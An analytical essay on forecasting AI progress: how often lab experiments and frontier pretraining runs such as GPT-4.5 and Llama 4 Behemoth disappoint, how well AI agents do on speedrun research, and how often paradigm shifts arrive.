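Labs test so many small ideas that luck largely averages out. Suppose a lab tests 1,000 in a year, 5% work, and each success makes training 2% more efficient. The 50 successes multiply to a gain of about 2.7 times. In a typical year the lab might have between 43 and 57 successes, for a gain between 2.3 and 3.1 times. Outsiders would see a smooth curve, although 95% of the ideas had failed. If the success rate fell to 2.5%, the gain would drop to about 1.6 times, and the curve would still be smooth. According to two analyses that METR cites, the arithmetic needed to match GPT-2, the 2019 model on which the speedrun is based, actually fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

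The calculation assumes that all successes are about the same size, but in practice they are not. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) measured the gains from experiments at Bing and found that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains, as quoted in Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing*. On average, an idea in that top group was worth about 145 times as much as an idea outside it.

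When payoffs are this skewed, the failure rate is a poor guide to how much a lab will gain. If one success in ten among the 30 independent bets in the earlier example is worth 50 units and the others are worth one, the lab can expect about 18 units in total, 15 of them from the large successes. But in about three years out of four it will have no large success and will gain only two or three units. A lab that raised its success rate from 10% to 15% by picking safer projects, but gave up the large successes, could expect only 4.5 units from 30 bets.

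Forecasters can therefore extrapolate the sum of many small gains, which changes smoothly, but they cannot use the past rate of small successes to predict when the next large one will come. In 2023, for example, they could not have used that rate to predict that reasoning models were about a year away.

Skewed payoffs also affect how a lab should test. Azevedo and colleagues concluded that a company facing them should run many small tests instead of a few large ones, because an enormous improvement is easy to spot even in a small sample. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, a 2026 review of this literature, repeats the advice.

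Labs can follow that advice only in part, because a small sample of users still consists of ordinary users, whereas a small model may behave differently from a large one. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the largest efficiency gains have come from innovations that help more as models grow, including the Transformer. Such an idea may look mediocre in a small test, so a lab that tests everything only at small scale might keep hundreds of half-percent gains and discard the idea that would have mattered most. Some large tests are therefore worth running even though most of them will fail. Full-scale runs can also disappoint for reasons specific to that scale.

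### Experiments run by AI

AI agents have made small experiments much cheaper, which could speed up research by raising the number of tries or the share that succeed. So far the evidence for more tries is much stronger.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a test of the difference. The AI company had two agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, spend about two weeks on a version of the speedrun where contestants try to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible, changing only the optimizer and related settings. The agents did about 10,000 runs. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

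The agents made their gains by combining and tuning known methods. In one round the researchers accepted only new ideas, and neither agent beat the baseline. The agents had also dropped some promising ideas too early, for instance by testing a new optimizer without first adjusting its learning rate, so some of these ideas may have failed because the agents tested them poorly.

A larger test in August had a similar result with stronger models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 attempts by 18 models without internet access. The best attempt, by Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, 82% of the way to the best human result of 2,600. No attempt produced a fundamentally new method. The researchers could not tell whether this was because of the models' limits or the contest's narrow rules, and more capable models have come out since.

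Nearly all the models thought of the same winning ideas, and the gap between strong and weak ones came mostly from how they handled failures. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of ideas after one bad run or mistook their own bugs for evidence against it. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice that way. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and went back to old failures after the recipe had changed. Claude Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had given up on, and Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. Better agents can lower the measured failure rate by keeping good ideas that a careless researcher would have discarded, even if their ideas are no better.

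Public reports probably make the agents look more productive than they are. METR (2026) warned in July that people mostly report successes, which makes it hard to generalize from their reports. By April, four of the speedrun's official records credited an AI system alongside a person. METR rated all four shallow or moderate, about the same as a random sample of recent human records, and could not tell how many failed attempts preceded them or how much the people had steered the work. The Decoder called the early results of METR's own speedrun tests underwhelming for what the agents cost.

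The success rate also tends to fall as a lab tries more ideas. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), a study of A/B testing, cautions that the average quality of ideas may fall when a company tests ten times as many, since people usually try their best ideas first. If a lab goes from 30 tries at a 10% success rate to 300 at 2%, its expected successes double from three to six. If the rate falls to 1%, the lab still expects only three successes and has ten times as many results to check.

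Agents that draw on the same literature and think of the same ideas are also a poor way to diversify research. As an extreme case, suppose that half the time none of the models' ideas will work, and half the time each has an independent 20% chance. The chance of at least one success is then about 50% with either 30 tries or 3,000. To do better, the lab would need ideas from other sources, such as people, a different kind of model, or experiments at a larger scale.

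## How often do full-scale training runs disappoint?

A lab can tolerate nine in ten of its small ideas failing. A failed full-scale training run is a bigger setback, because the run combines the ideas that survived, uses tens of thousands of chips for months, and may be the lab's only attempt at that size for a year or more. Outsiders can identify about 17 such runs since 2023 at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Five of them probably disappointed their labs, but the evidence is solid for only two of those five.

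Some runs fail technically, meaning training breaks down or the finished model's loss is higher than the lab forecast. Others reach the expected loss, but the model is worth less than the lab hoped, often because a cheaper method has appeared in the meantime. Forecasting from small runs reduces the risk of technical failure somewhat, but it doesn't reduce the risk that a better alternative appears before the model is finished.

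### GPT-4.5

OpenAI spent about two years on GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion. Team members later described the project in a video, which Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* and Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quote at length. They started because they knew a big new computing cluster was coming. They prepared for a year, doing several very large trial runs, and the project eventually took hundreds of people. The goal was a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. That fits the version number, since by OpenAI's convention a whole number stood for a hundredfold increase, and half a number for a tenfold one.

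Unnamed insiders were the first to report trouble. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* (2024) cited two people who said the model had missed OpenAI's targets after a first round of training ended in September 2024. According to Bloomberg, the model was weak at coding partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it on.

OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as a research preview, describing it in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) as "our largest and best model for chat yet". Chief executive Sam Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", as *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* notes. By Lockwood's figures, developers paid 15 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the online publication Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than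 Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. His account appears in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

The training run itself seems to have worked. GPT-4.5's loss was clearly lower than GPT-4o's, and team members listed predictable loss among the defining features of the GPT series. But OpenAI has never published its forecast for this run, so outsiders can't check whether the run met it. The 2020 scaling law would give a loss of about 0.81 for ten times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4.5 reached only 0.876. The run could have fallen short, or the gap could exist because the law includes no minimum below which loss can't fall and because OpenAI changed its tokenizer. If the new tokens were 5% longer, the equivalent loss on GPT-4's tokens would be 0.83.

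The GPT-4.5 team said that users liked the model much more than expected, and that it had subtle abilities nobody had predicted. Lockwood disagrees and calls the model "not very interesting". Its main problem was that OpenAI had found a better use for the money. The company released o1-preview in the same month that GPT-4.5's first round of training ended. The full o1 had a loss similar to GPT-4o's but outscored GPT-4.5 on the capability index.

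OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, because reasoning training needs a lot of high-quality data and many experiments, which cost more on a large model. Competitors were already ahead in coding. OpenAI instead built GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

### OpenAI from GPT-4o to early 2026

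The strongest claim about OpenAI's difficulties comes from *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. It says that since GPT-4o, in May 2024, OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new frontier model "that was broadly deployed". People who leave out the quoted words make the claim much stronger. OpenAI did complete GPT-4.5, which it offered at launch only to developers and Pro subscribers and soon afterwards to other paying subscribers, so the claim depends on what counts as broad deployment. The article gives no source for the claim, which it uses to show how good Google's chips are.

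OpenAI's loss record, published a year later, fits the careful version of the claim. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads the record as showing that, apart from GPT-4.5, the loss did not start improving again until GPT-5.3. The record doesn't show whether OpenAI tried larger runs that failed or chose not to try them.

According to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information, methods that had improved smaller models stopped working when OpenAI scaled up GPT-5. OpenAI was also developing a model called Shallotpeat to fix bugs in its pretraining. In a memo to staff, Altman praised Google's recent work, especially in pretraining, where The Information said OpenAI had recently struggled.

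On the other hand, You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A training run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have needed at least 200,000, and probably more, for about three months. He told Transformer that tying up that many would have been "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed chips for its users and its experiments. Probably both explanations are true, and the success of reasoning models made the pretraining problems less urgent to fix.

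### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's case looks more like a technical failure. Behemoth was a mixture of experts with 288 billion active parameters, and Meta had publicly called it one of the smartest models in the world, according to *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025). Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that Meta planned internally to release it in April 2025, then in June, then in the autumn or later. Meta never publicly committed to any of these dates, according to *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). Capital Brief reported that staff doubted the improvement over earlier models was big enough to justify a release.

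In *Meta Superintelligence*, another SemiAnalysis article, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) attribute what went wrong to poor coordination, a change of data and two design choices.

The first design choice concerned attention, the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens. The computation required quadruples when the text doubles in length. To reduce it, Meta cut the text into blocks and, in most layers, let each token draw only on earlier tokens in its own block. The first token of each block therefore had no earlier tokens to draw on in those layers. A chain of reasoning can run across many blocks, so this design made Behemoth a poor base for reasoning training. Patel and colleagues think Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed this in time.

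The second was the way Meta assigned tokens to experts, the groups of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. Usually each token goes to the experts that suit it best, which can overload popular experts. Meta instead had each expert select its tokens, which spreads the work evenly. But during training, each expert selects from a whole passage, so its selection depends on later tokens, which don't exist yet when the model is generating text. Meta switched to the usual method partway through training. SemiAnalysis believes the result was meaningfully worse than if Meta had used the usual method from the start.

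Meta also switched during the run from public web data to text from its own web crawler, and had trouble cleaning and deduplicating the new text. Patel and colleagues say Meta put some design choices into the model without properly testing them at small scale.

The delays are well supported, but the explanation is less certain. SemiAnalysis presents it as its own belief, and Meta has published no loss for the run. Dwarkesh's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* reports a rumour that Llama 4 was underwhelming because the model's experts chose their tokens. This agrees with SemiAnalysis, but both accounts may come from the same people.

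### Google, Anthropic and xAI

The 2024 Bloomberg article also cited three people who said Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Dwarkesh passes on a rumour that Gemini 2 Pro suffered from token dropping, in which an overloaded expert doesn't process some of the tokens sent to it. Google's rivals came to envy its pretraining after Gemini 3 came out in November 2025.

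In May 2026, Google said Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June, but it missed that date. According to Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, the model was weak at coding. Google added more programming examples to its training data in late June, but the model improved less than it wanted, and it restarted training. Google said only that it was testing the model with partners. It's unclear whether the restart included pretraining or just the later stages.

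By August, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google had silently cancelled the model. They also put Google's chances of building a leading model again at zero, but Gemini 4 is now among the strongest public models.

Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the release had slipped, though chief executive Dario Amodei said the company still planned to release it. Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic as saying it removed the model from its website because of a marketing decision to show only available models. Outsiders cannot tell whether the run failed or Anthropic decided that a smaller model was better value.

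xAI's Grok 4 finished training and reached users, and its disappointment was relative. Transformer reports that xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". The outcome suggests that a lab can't make up for an inferior recipe just by spending more on the run.

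### Why problems appear only at full size

More hardware means more failures. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a run on 1,000 chips loses one about every two days, and a run on 100,000 chips loses about 55 a day. Soumith (2024), one of the creators of the training software PyTorch, writes that at 10,000 chips something is always failing, and that some errors are silent, so the run continues with wrong numbers. GPT-4.5 was too big for any one of OpenAI's clusters, so the team trained it across several. Early in the run, the estimated time to finish was about two years, but it fell as engineers fixed problems.

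Rare software bugs are also hard to catch in small runs. During GPT-4.5's training, the program crashed once every 100 to 1,000 steps. A 200-step test has an 82% chance of missing a crash that happens once every 1,000 steps. When the engineers voted on the likely cause, the fewest votes went to the real one, a faulty summing function in PyTorch that few other users triggered. Fixing it resolved several problems that had seemed unrelated.

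Some numerical errors grow with the size of the run. Dwarkesh heard that the original GPT-4 run started badly because OpenAI added up its training signals in a 16-bit number format. The gaps between the numbers this format can represent widen as the numbers get larger, and just above 2,048 it can represent only every second whole number. Adding 1 to a running total 10,000 times would therefore give 2,048, while a small run that adds it only 1,000 times would get the right answer.

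Combining many improvements adds another risk. If a lab puts 30 changes into its recipe and each independently has a 97% chance of still working at full size, all 30 will work only about 40% of the time. Dwarkesh's unnamed source stressed discipline in combining changes, because small biases add up while random errors tend to average out. The source also expected each new scale to bring new bugs, even for a lab that has fixed the old ones.

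Data can run short too. If a lab follows the rule that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much text. OpenAI's team said that data, rather than compute, limited GPT-4.5 in some respects. Overlap between test data and training data can also make a model look more capable than it is. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis report that OpenAI thought its GPT-4.5 experiments were generalizing well, then found partway through that parts of its private test code were copies of public code, which the model had memorized. In the video, the team still called that codebase their best test set. If that report is right, OpenAI's forecasts would have been too optimistic until someone noticed the copied code.

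A run can avoid all these problems and still lose its value while the lab is working on it, as GPT-4.5 did because of reasoning training. A rival's release can do the same to a finished product. GPT-5 was three months old when Google released Gemini 3, which gave users something better to compare it with. In early December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had declared a "code red".

### A rough count

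The table has one entry for each new flagship model since 2023 that probably had its own large pretraining run. Labs rarely announce which models have a new base, so the selection is partly guesswork.

| Lab | Runs counted | Probable disappointments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Spud, the base of GPT-6.2 | GPT-4.5 |
| Google | the first Gemini, Gemini 2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Pro, Gemini 4 | Gemini 2 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Pro |
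| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Opus, Claude Opus 4, Claude Mythos Preview | Claude 3.5 Opus |
| Meta | Llama 3 405B, Behemoth | Behemoth |
| xAI | Grok 3 and 4, which probably share a base | none |

Counting five disappointments in 17 runs gives a rate of 29%. The evidence is strong only for GPT-4.5 and Behemoth, and counting just those two gives 12%. Counting Grok 4 as a sixth disappointment raises the rate to 35%. The sample is also small. If the runs were independent, chance alone would give a 95% interval of about 13% to 53% around five in 17.

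Because labs keep many runs secret, the true rate could be higher or lower than the table's. The table omits OpenAI's failed attempts to scale up before GPT-5 because nobody outside knows how many were full-size runs. If three were, the rate would be 40%. But runs that go to plan attract no leaks, and Anthropic alone finished three models between July and October 2026 that it didn't release at the time. Adding ten uncounted successes to the table instead would lower the rate to 19%.

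Leaks about runs in progress are also poor evidence of how they will end. A member of the GPT-4.5 team, asked how often a run looks really bad and then turns out fine, said probably about half the time. GPT-4 counts as a success despite reported trouble at the start of its training.

### Were the failures only delays?

OpenAI's later results suggest that its problems with large-scale pretraining were temporary. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reports that the company finished pretraining its Spud model in March 2026 and closed its video app, Sora, partly to free up computers for it. By August, Kan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining issues and was working on a much larger model.

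The steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 looks less unusual over a longer period. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the internal model of November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.732, or about 0.05 a year. That is consistent with OpenAI working through a backlog of improvements, though the average doesn't prove it.

Even so, the delay hurt OpenAI. It took about 21 months after GPT-4o for losses to start falling again, and in that time Anthropic took the lead in coding and Google in pretraining. OpenAI stayed competitive because reasoning training gave it another way to improve. A forecaster who watched only the capability index would hardly have noticed the pretraining trouble, since the best public score kept rising by about 14 points a year.

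Meta had no such substitute. Behemoth's remaining use was to generate output for training the smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, which, according to Patel and colleagues, inherited some of its limits. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by building a new research team, with typical pay offers of $200 million over four years. Because different people would build the next model with a different recipe, Behemoth's small-scale results would have been little help in forecasting it.

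## How have paradigm shifts been spaced in the history of the field?

A paradigm shift is a change in the field's dominant method that opens a new source of progress, such as the reasoning training that kept OpenAI competitive. The field has had between three and a dozen since 2012, depending on what one counts. If they arrive at random, those counts imply a 19% to 56% chance of another in the next year.

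### What counts as a shift

Published lists of major advances overlap very little, and only the Transformer is on all three described here. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives four examples of general methods that let researchers use more compute: convolutional networks (which look for the same small patterns all over an image), training on graphics chips, the Transformer, and the pretraining of large language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for ideas whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Up to 2023 it found only the Transformer and the corrected rule, used to train Chinchilla, for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used a similar test, and its list includes mixtures of experts and sparse attention, which lets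 each token draw on only some of the earlier ones.

The lists differ partly because their makers measure different things. Gundlach's team measured how much compute an idea saves in reaching a given loss, a measure that would miss reasoning training. For this reason, the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) puts reasoning, human feedback and tool use in a separate category.

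People also disagree about what counts as a paradigm shift. A strict list since 2012 might have three entries: deep networks for images, the Transformer and reasoning models. Adding large-scale pretraining and training from human feedback makes five. A looser list of seven could also include diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and agents that use tools. The total reaches twelve if the list also includes deep reinforcement learning for games, the sequence-to-sequence networks of 2014, residual networks, mixtures of experts and the Chinchilla correction.

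Longer histories have fewer turning points per decade. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes the history of AI as a contest between a symbolic camp, which wrote rules for machines to follow, and a connectionist camp, which built networks that learn from examples. The table below gives two dates for each shift, both of which are judgments. One is for the first paper or program that used the method in a recognizable form, and the other is for the first product that an industry or the public saw as new.

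| Shift before 2012 | First paper or program | First product widely seen as new | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic systems | Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems, 1956 | XCON, which configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, 1980 | 24 years |
| First neural networks | Perceptron, 1958 | None that lasted | |
| Neural-network revival | Backpropagation, a way to trace errors back to individual parameters, 1986 | Bank machines that read handwritten checks, mid-1990s | About 10 years |
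| Statistical learning | IBM's statistical translation, 1990 | Google Translate, 2006 | 16 years |

| Shift since 2012 | First paper | First product widely seen as new | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks for images | AlexNet, University of Toronto, December 2012 | Google Photos, May 2015 | 29 months |
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | Google Search with the BERT language model, October 2019 | 28 months |
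| Large-scale pretraining | OpenAI's first GPT, June 2018 | GPT-3, sold to developers from June 2020 | 24 months |
| Training from human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind, June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 65 months |
| Reasoning models | Stanford and Google, March 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 30 months |

The lag has shrunk from decades to a few years, and four of the five recent lags are between 24 and 30 months. That regularity depends on the choice of dates. The first human-feedback paper was about training simulated robots and game players. Counting instead from September 2019, when OpenAI applied the method to a language model, cuts the human-feedback lag to 38 months. Most people first noticed the Transformer through ChatGPT, and counting to ChatGPT's release would stretch the Transformer's lag to 65 months.

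Even so, in every recent case the method behind a shift was public at least two years before the product. A lab planning a generation for 2028 can expect that the idea behind the next shift already exists. The difficulty is recognizing it among many others, most of which will fail. Labs also publish less than they did in 2017, so the idea may now be described only in a competitor's internal documents.

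### Does the spacing look random?

The five recent products came 53, 8, 29 and 22 months apart, averaging 28 months. The standard deviation of these gaps is 67% of the average, compared with 0% for perfectly regular arrivals and typically around 90% for four gaps between random arrivals. A random process would produce gaps at least this even about 31% of the time, so the record is consistent with random timing.

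The first papers are spaced even less evenly. The Transformer and human-feedback papers came out in the same month, the first GPT paper followed a year later, and the next paper on this list came almost four years after that. The standard deviation of the gaps is 93% of their average, about what random timing would produce. Four gaps are too few to rule out a regular pattern hidden by noise, but nobody could use such a pattern to predict when the next shift will come.

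### Estimating the chance of another shift

If paradigm shifts seem to arrive at random, the natural tool is the Poisson model, which forecasters use for events such as earthquakes. It assumes that shifts arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ per year, so the chance of seeing none in the next t years is e^(−λt).

The few past paradigm shifts give only a rough idea of how often they occur. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows how to allow for this uncertainty. The older method, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of success in the next trial as (S+1)/(N+2) after S successes in N trials. For events spread over time, the answer depends on the length chosen for a trial. In the paper's example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years. The rule gives a 67% chance of another decade without one if each trial is a decade, but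 52% if each trial is a year.

To remove the problem, Sevilla and Erdil start from a distribution for λ that looks the same in any unit of time, with density proportional to 1/λ. After n events in T years, the updated distribution for λ has an average of n/T, and its spread narrows as n grows. Averaging e^(−λt) over that distribution gives (T/(T+t))^n. The chance of at least one shift in the next t years is therefore

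1 − (T/(T+t))^n.

For the period from late 2012 to late 2026, T is 14:

| Shifts counted since 2012 | Within 6 months | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 19% | 33% | 60% |
| 5 | 16% | 29% | 49% | 78% |
| 7 | 22% | 38% | 61% | 88% |
| 12 | 34% | 56% | 80% | 97% |

Uncertainty about the rate hardly changes the estimates for one year. Treating the average rate as exact gives a 19%, 39% or 58% chance of at least one shift, based on lists of 3, 7 and 12 past shifts. The definition of a shift changes the result far more, so a lab using these estimates first has to decide which kind of shift would change its plans. A company choosing between pretraining and RL compute probably cares about the list of 3.

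The exponent also depends on why the record begins in 2012. It begins then because AlexNet was a shift, and in that case Sevilla and Erdil recommend n. If the starting date had been chosen for an unrelated reason, they would recommend n + 1, which would raise the one-year figures to 24%, 42% and 59%.

### What the model leaves out

The Poisson model assumes that 2026 is as likely to produce a shift as 2013, although AI research now uses far more people and computers. If research effort has doubled every three years and each unit of effort is equally likely to yield a shift, next year's effort would equal about 27% of all the effort since 2012, whereas one year is only 7% of the time since then. With five shifts counted, the estimated chance of a shift next year would rise from 29% to 70%.

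The record gives some reason to doubt that version. Under the same assumption, about 42% of the effort would have come after September 2024, when the latest shift in the table became public. The chance that none of five shifts would fall in that period is about 6%. Either ideas have become harder to find as effort has grown, or the period contains a shift that nobody has listed yet. People recognize shifts late, so a list made in 2030 may well include something from 2025 or 2026.

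Shifts may follow the size of training runs rather than the calendar. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1 times a year. While that continues, counting shifts per tenfold increase in compute gives the same estimate as counting them per year. If growth slowed to about 2 times a year, the one-year estimate based on seven shifts would fall from 38% to 22%.

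The assumption of independence is the least realistic. Large-scale pretraining of language models took off on the Transformer, ChatGPT relied on applying human feedback to a pretrained model, and reasoning training needed a model that could already solve some problems. Each shift made the next one possible, which can produce both clusters, like the three first papers of 2017 and 2018, and long stretches in which labs mostly exploit the last shift. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes 2022 to 2024 as such a stretch, largely spent scaling up models and data. He saw bigger changes returning in 2025, with working RL, new forms of attention and the Muon optimizer.

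### Jumps in other technologies

A longer record might come from outside AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for sudden leaps in the history of technology to learn how likely one is in AI. The researchers compiled 38 trends from 21 case studies, which ranged from ship sizes to superconductors. At each point in a trend, they calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate had arrived at once. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

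They called jumps of more than 10 years substantial and jumps of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if they judged by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the jump well outside any plausible continuation.

| | All substantial jumps | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

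*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of the ten events that produced the 14 large, robust jumps. The first nuclear weapons released around 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. A thousand years of work on explosives had only raised that ratio from about 0.5 to 2. Other events include the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic.

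Whether an advance looks like a jump can depend on which curve is fitted to the data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. Grace found that a hyperbola fitted the sizes better, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Forecasters who fit exponentials and hyperbolas to AI benchmarks face the same ambiguity.

Critics have mostly objected to how the cases were selected. One reader of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a forum post that draws on these cases, said they leave out important technologies that developed smoothly. AI Impacts (2019) agrees that its sample is skewed, because it was deliberately looking for discontinuous technologies. It therefore treats its finding that 32% of trends had a large, robust jump as an upper bound for technology in general.

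Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump equal to even 10 years of progress at the earlier rate. The trends were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won, although the image-recognition comparison rests on only two earlier years of results. Reasoning models would not have qualified either, since OpenAI's o1 was about 10 points above the old trend on Epoch AI's index, which is less than two years of progress at the old rate.

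Paradigm shifts in AI look more like the study's changes of slope. After a new family of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. A lab that misses a change of slope makes an error that starts small and grows. The 10-point error for o1 had doubled by June 2026. A shift that arrives while a lab is building its next generation may therefore cause a larger forecast error for the generation after that.

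### A few large ideas or many small ones

The smooth curves of AI progress could come from many small ideas arriving steadily, or from a few large ones whose benefits accumulated over years. The usual measure of progress from new ideas is how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over about nine years, that compounds to a gain of about 22,000 times. The paper attributed a gain of about 7 times to the Transformer, which is 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. The remaining 80% seems consistent with many ideas arriving steadily.

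Gundlach and colleagues tested that picture by training models with the old and new methods. They used small Transformers and LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modeling before the Transformer. Each change to a single component, such as the optimizer or the way the model tracks word order, saved less than half the compute. Combining the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

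The architecture itself behaved differently. At a weak level of performance the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and at a stronger level it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives this breakdown:

| Source of the gain | Compute saved at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer in place of LSTM | 352 times | 72% |
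| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other ideas counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The gains from two ideas multiply to roughly 3,400 times, which accounts for 88% of the measured progress. A field that switched to the Transformer in 2017 and then only bought bigger computers would still have shown rising efficiency every year, because the Transformer's lead over the LSTM kept growing. The 8-month halving time is therefore weak evidence that new ideas arrive every few months.

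The estimate depends on a very long extrapolation, from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 operations to conclusions that reach as far as 10^23. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, where he revisits his earlier result. The total also falls short of his 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data or from many small ideas that the experiments left out. His figure may also be too high, since he accepts that a critic's objection to his method could be "devastating". He now thinks that better data and a few ideas whose gains grow with scale both play an important part.

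The evidence for better data has since become stronger. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. That is a factor of about 1.5 a year for data and 1.2 for recipes. Together they cut the compute by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 that multiplying the two gains would give.

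They study the period after the Transformer, which falls between shifts, when a lab can expect steady gains from patient work on data. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text. They also argue that new designs mostly helped by making larger training runs possible, which a test at a fixed small budget can't measure.

Other evidence also suggests that progress between shifts has been modest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that all improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the Transformer, probably amount to less than a 10-fold gain. As a check, it considers Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2's performance for $73 instead of about $43,000. A plausible split of that 600-fold saving is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from fitting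 the software to the hardware, and 8 from better data.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a less extreme mix. In a 2025 passage quoted in the same post, he wrote that labs often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and "every once in a while very large ones" of about 10x. He estimated the combined gain at about 4x a year. The post suggests that he counts some gains twice, for instance by crediting engineers with restoring efficiency that was lost in moving to a larger cluster. Amodei can see unpublished work that outsiders can't, so neither figure is conclusive.

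All these measurements leave out reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate that the shift to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If so, one idea in 2024 contributed about as much as all the improvements to the core method since 2018.

### Did the large ideas need large computers?

Small experiments have often been enough to develop new ideas, though a lab that runs only small tests might miss the next shift. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 ideas used in pretraining two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training run, or on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Google's team developed the Transformer on a single machine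 with eight chips, using about 4 × 10^19 operations.

These figures are too low for the whole search, since published papers leave out most failed experiments and often the later full-size tests. The requirements are also rising. Among ideas that needed substantial compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year.

The Transformer was easy to spot because its advantage was already visible at the scale of 2017. Sanderson and colleagues calculate from the original translation results that it matched the best competitors with 20 to 50 times less compute. In their own experiments with two sizes of small model, other ideas that depend on scale made the smaller model worse and matched the ordinary design only at the larger size.

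The Chinchilla correction required large training runs because the old and new rules for dividing compute between model size and training data give almost the same result in the range that Kaplan's team tested in 2020. They diverge only in larger runs. DeepMind found the error in 2022, fairly soon after it became expensive for labs.

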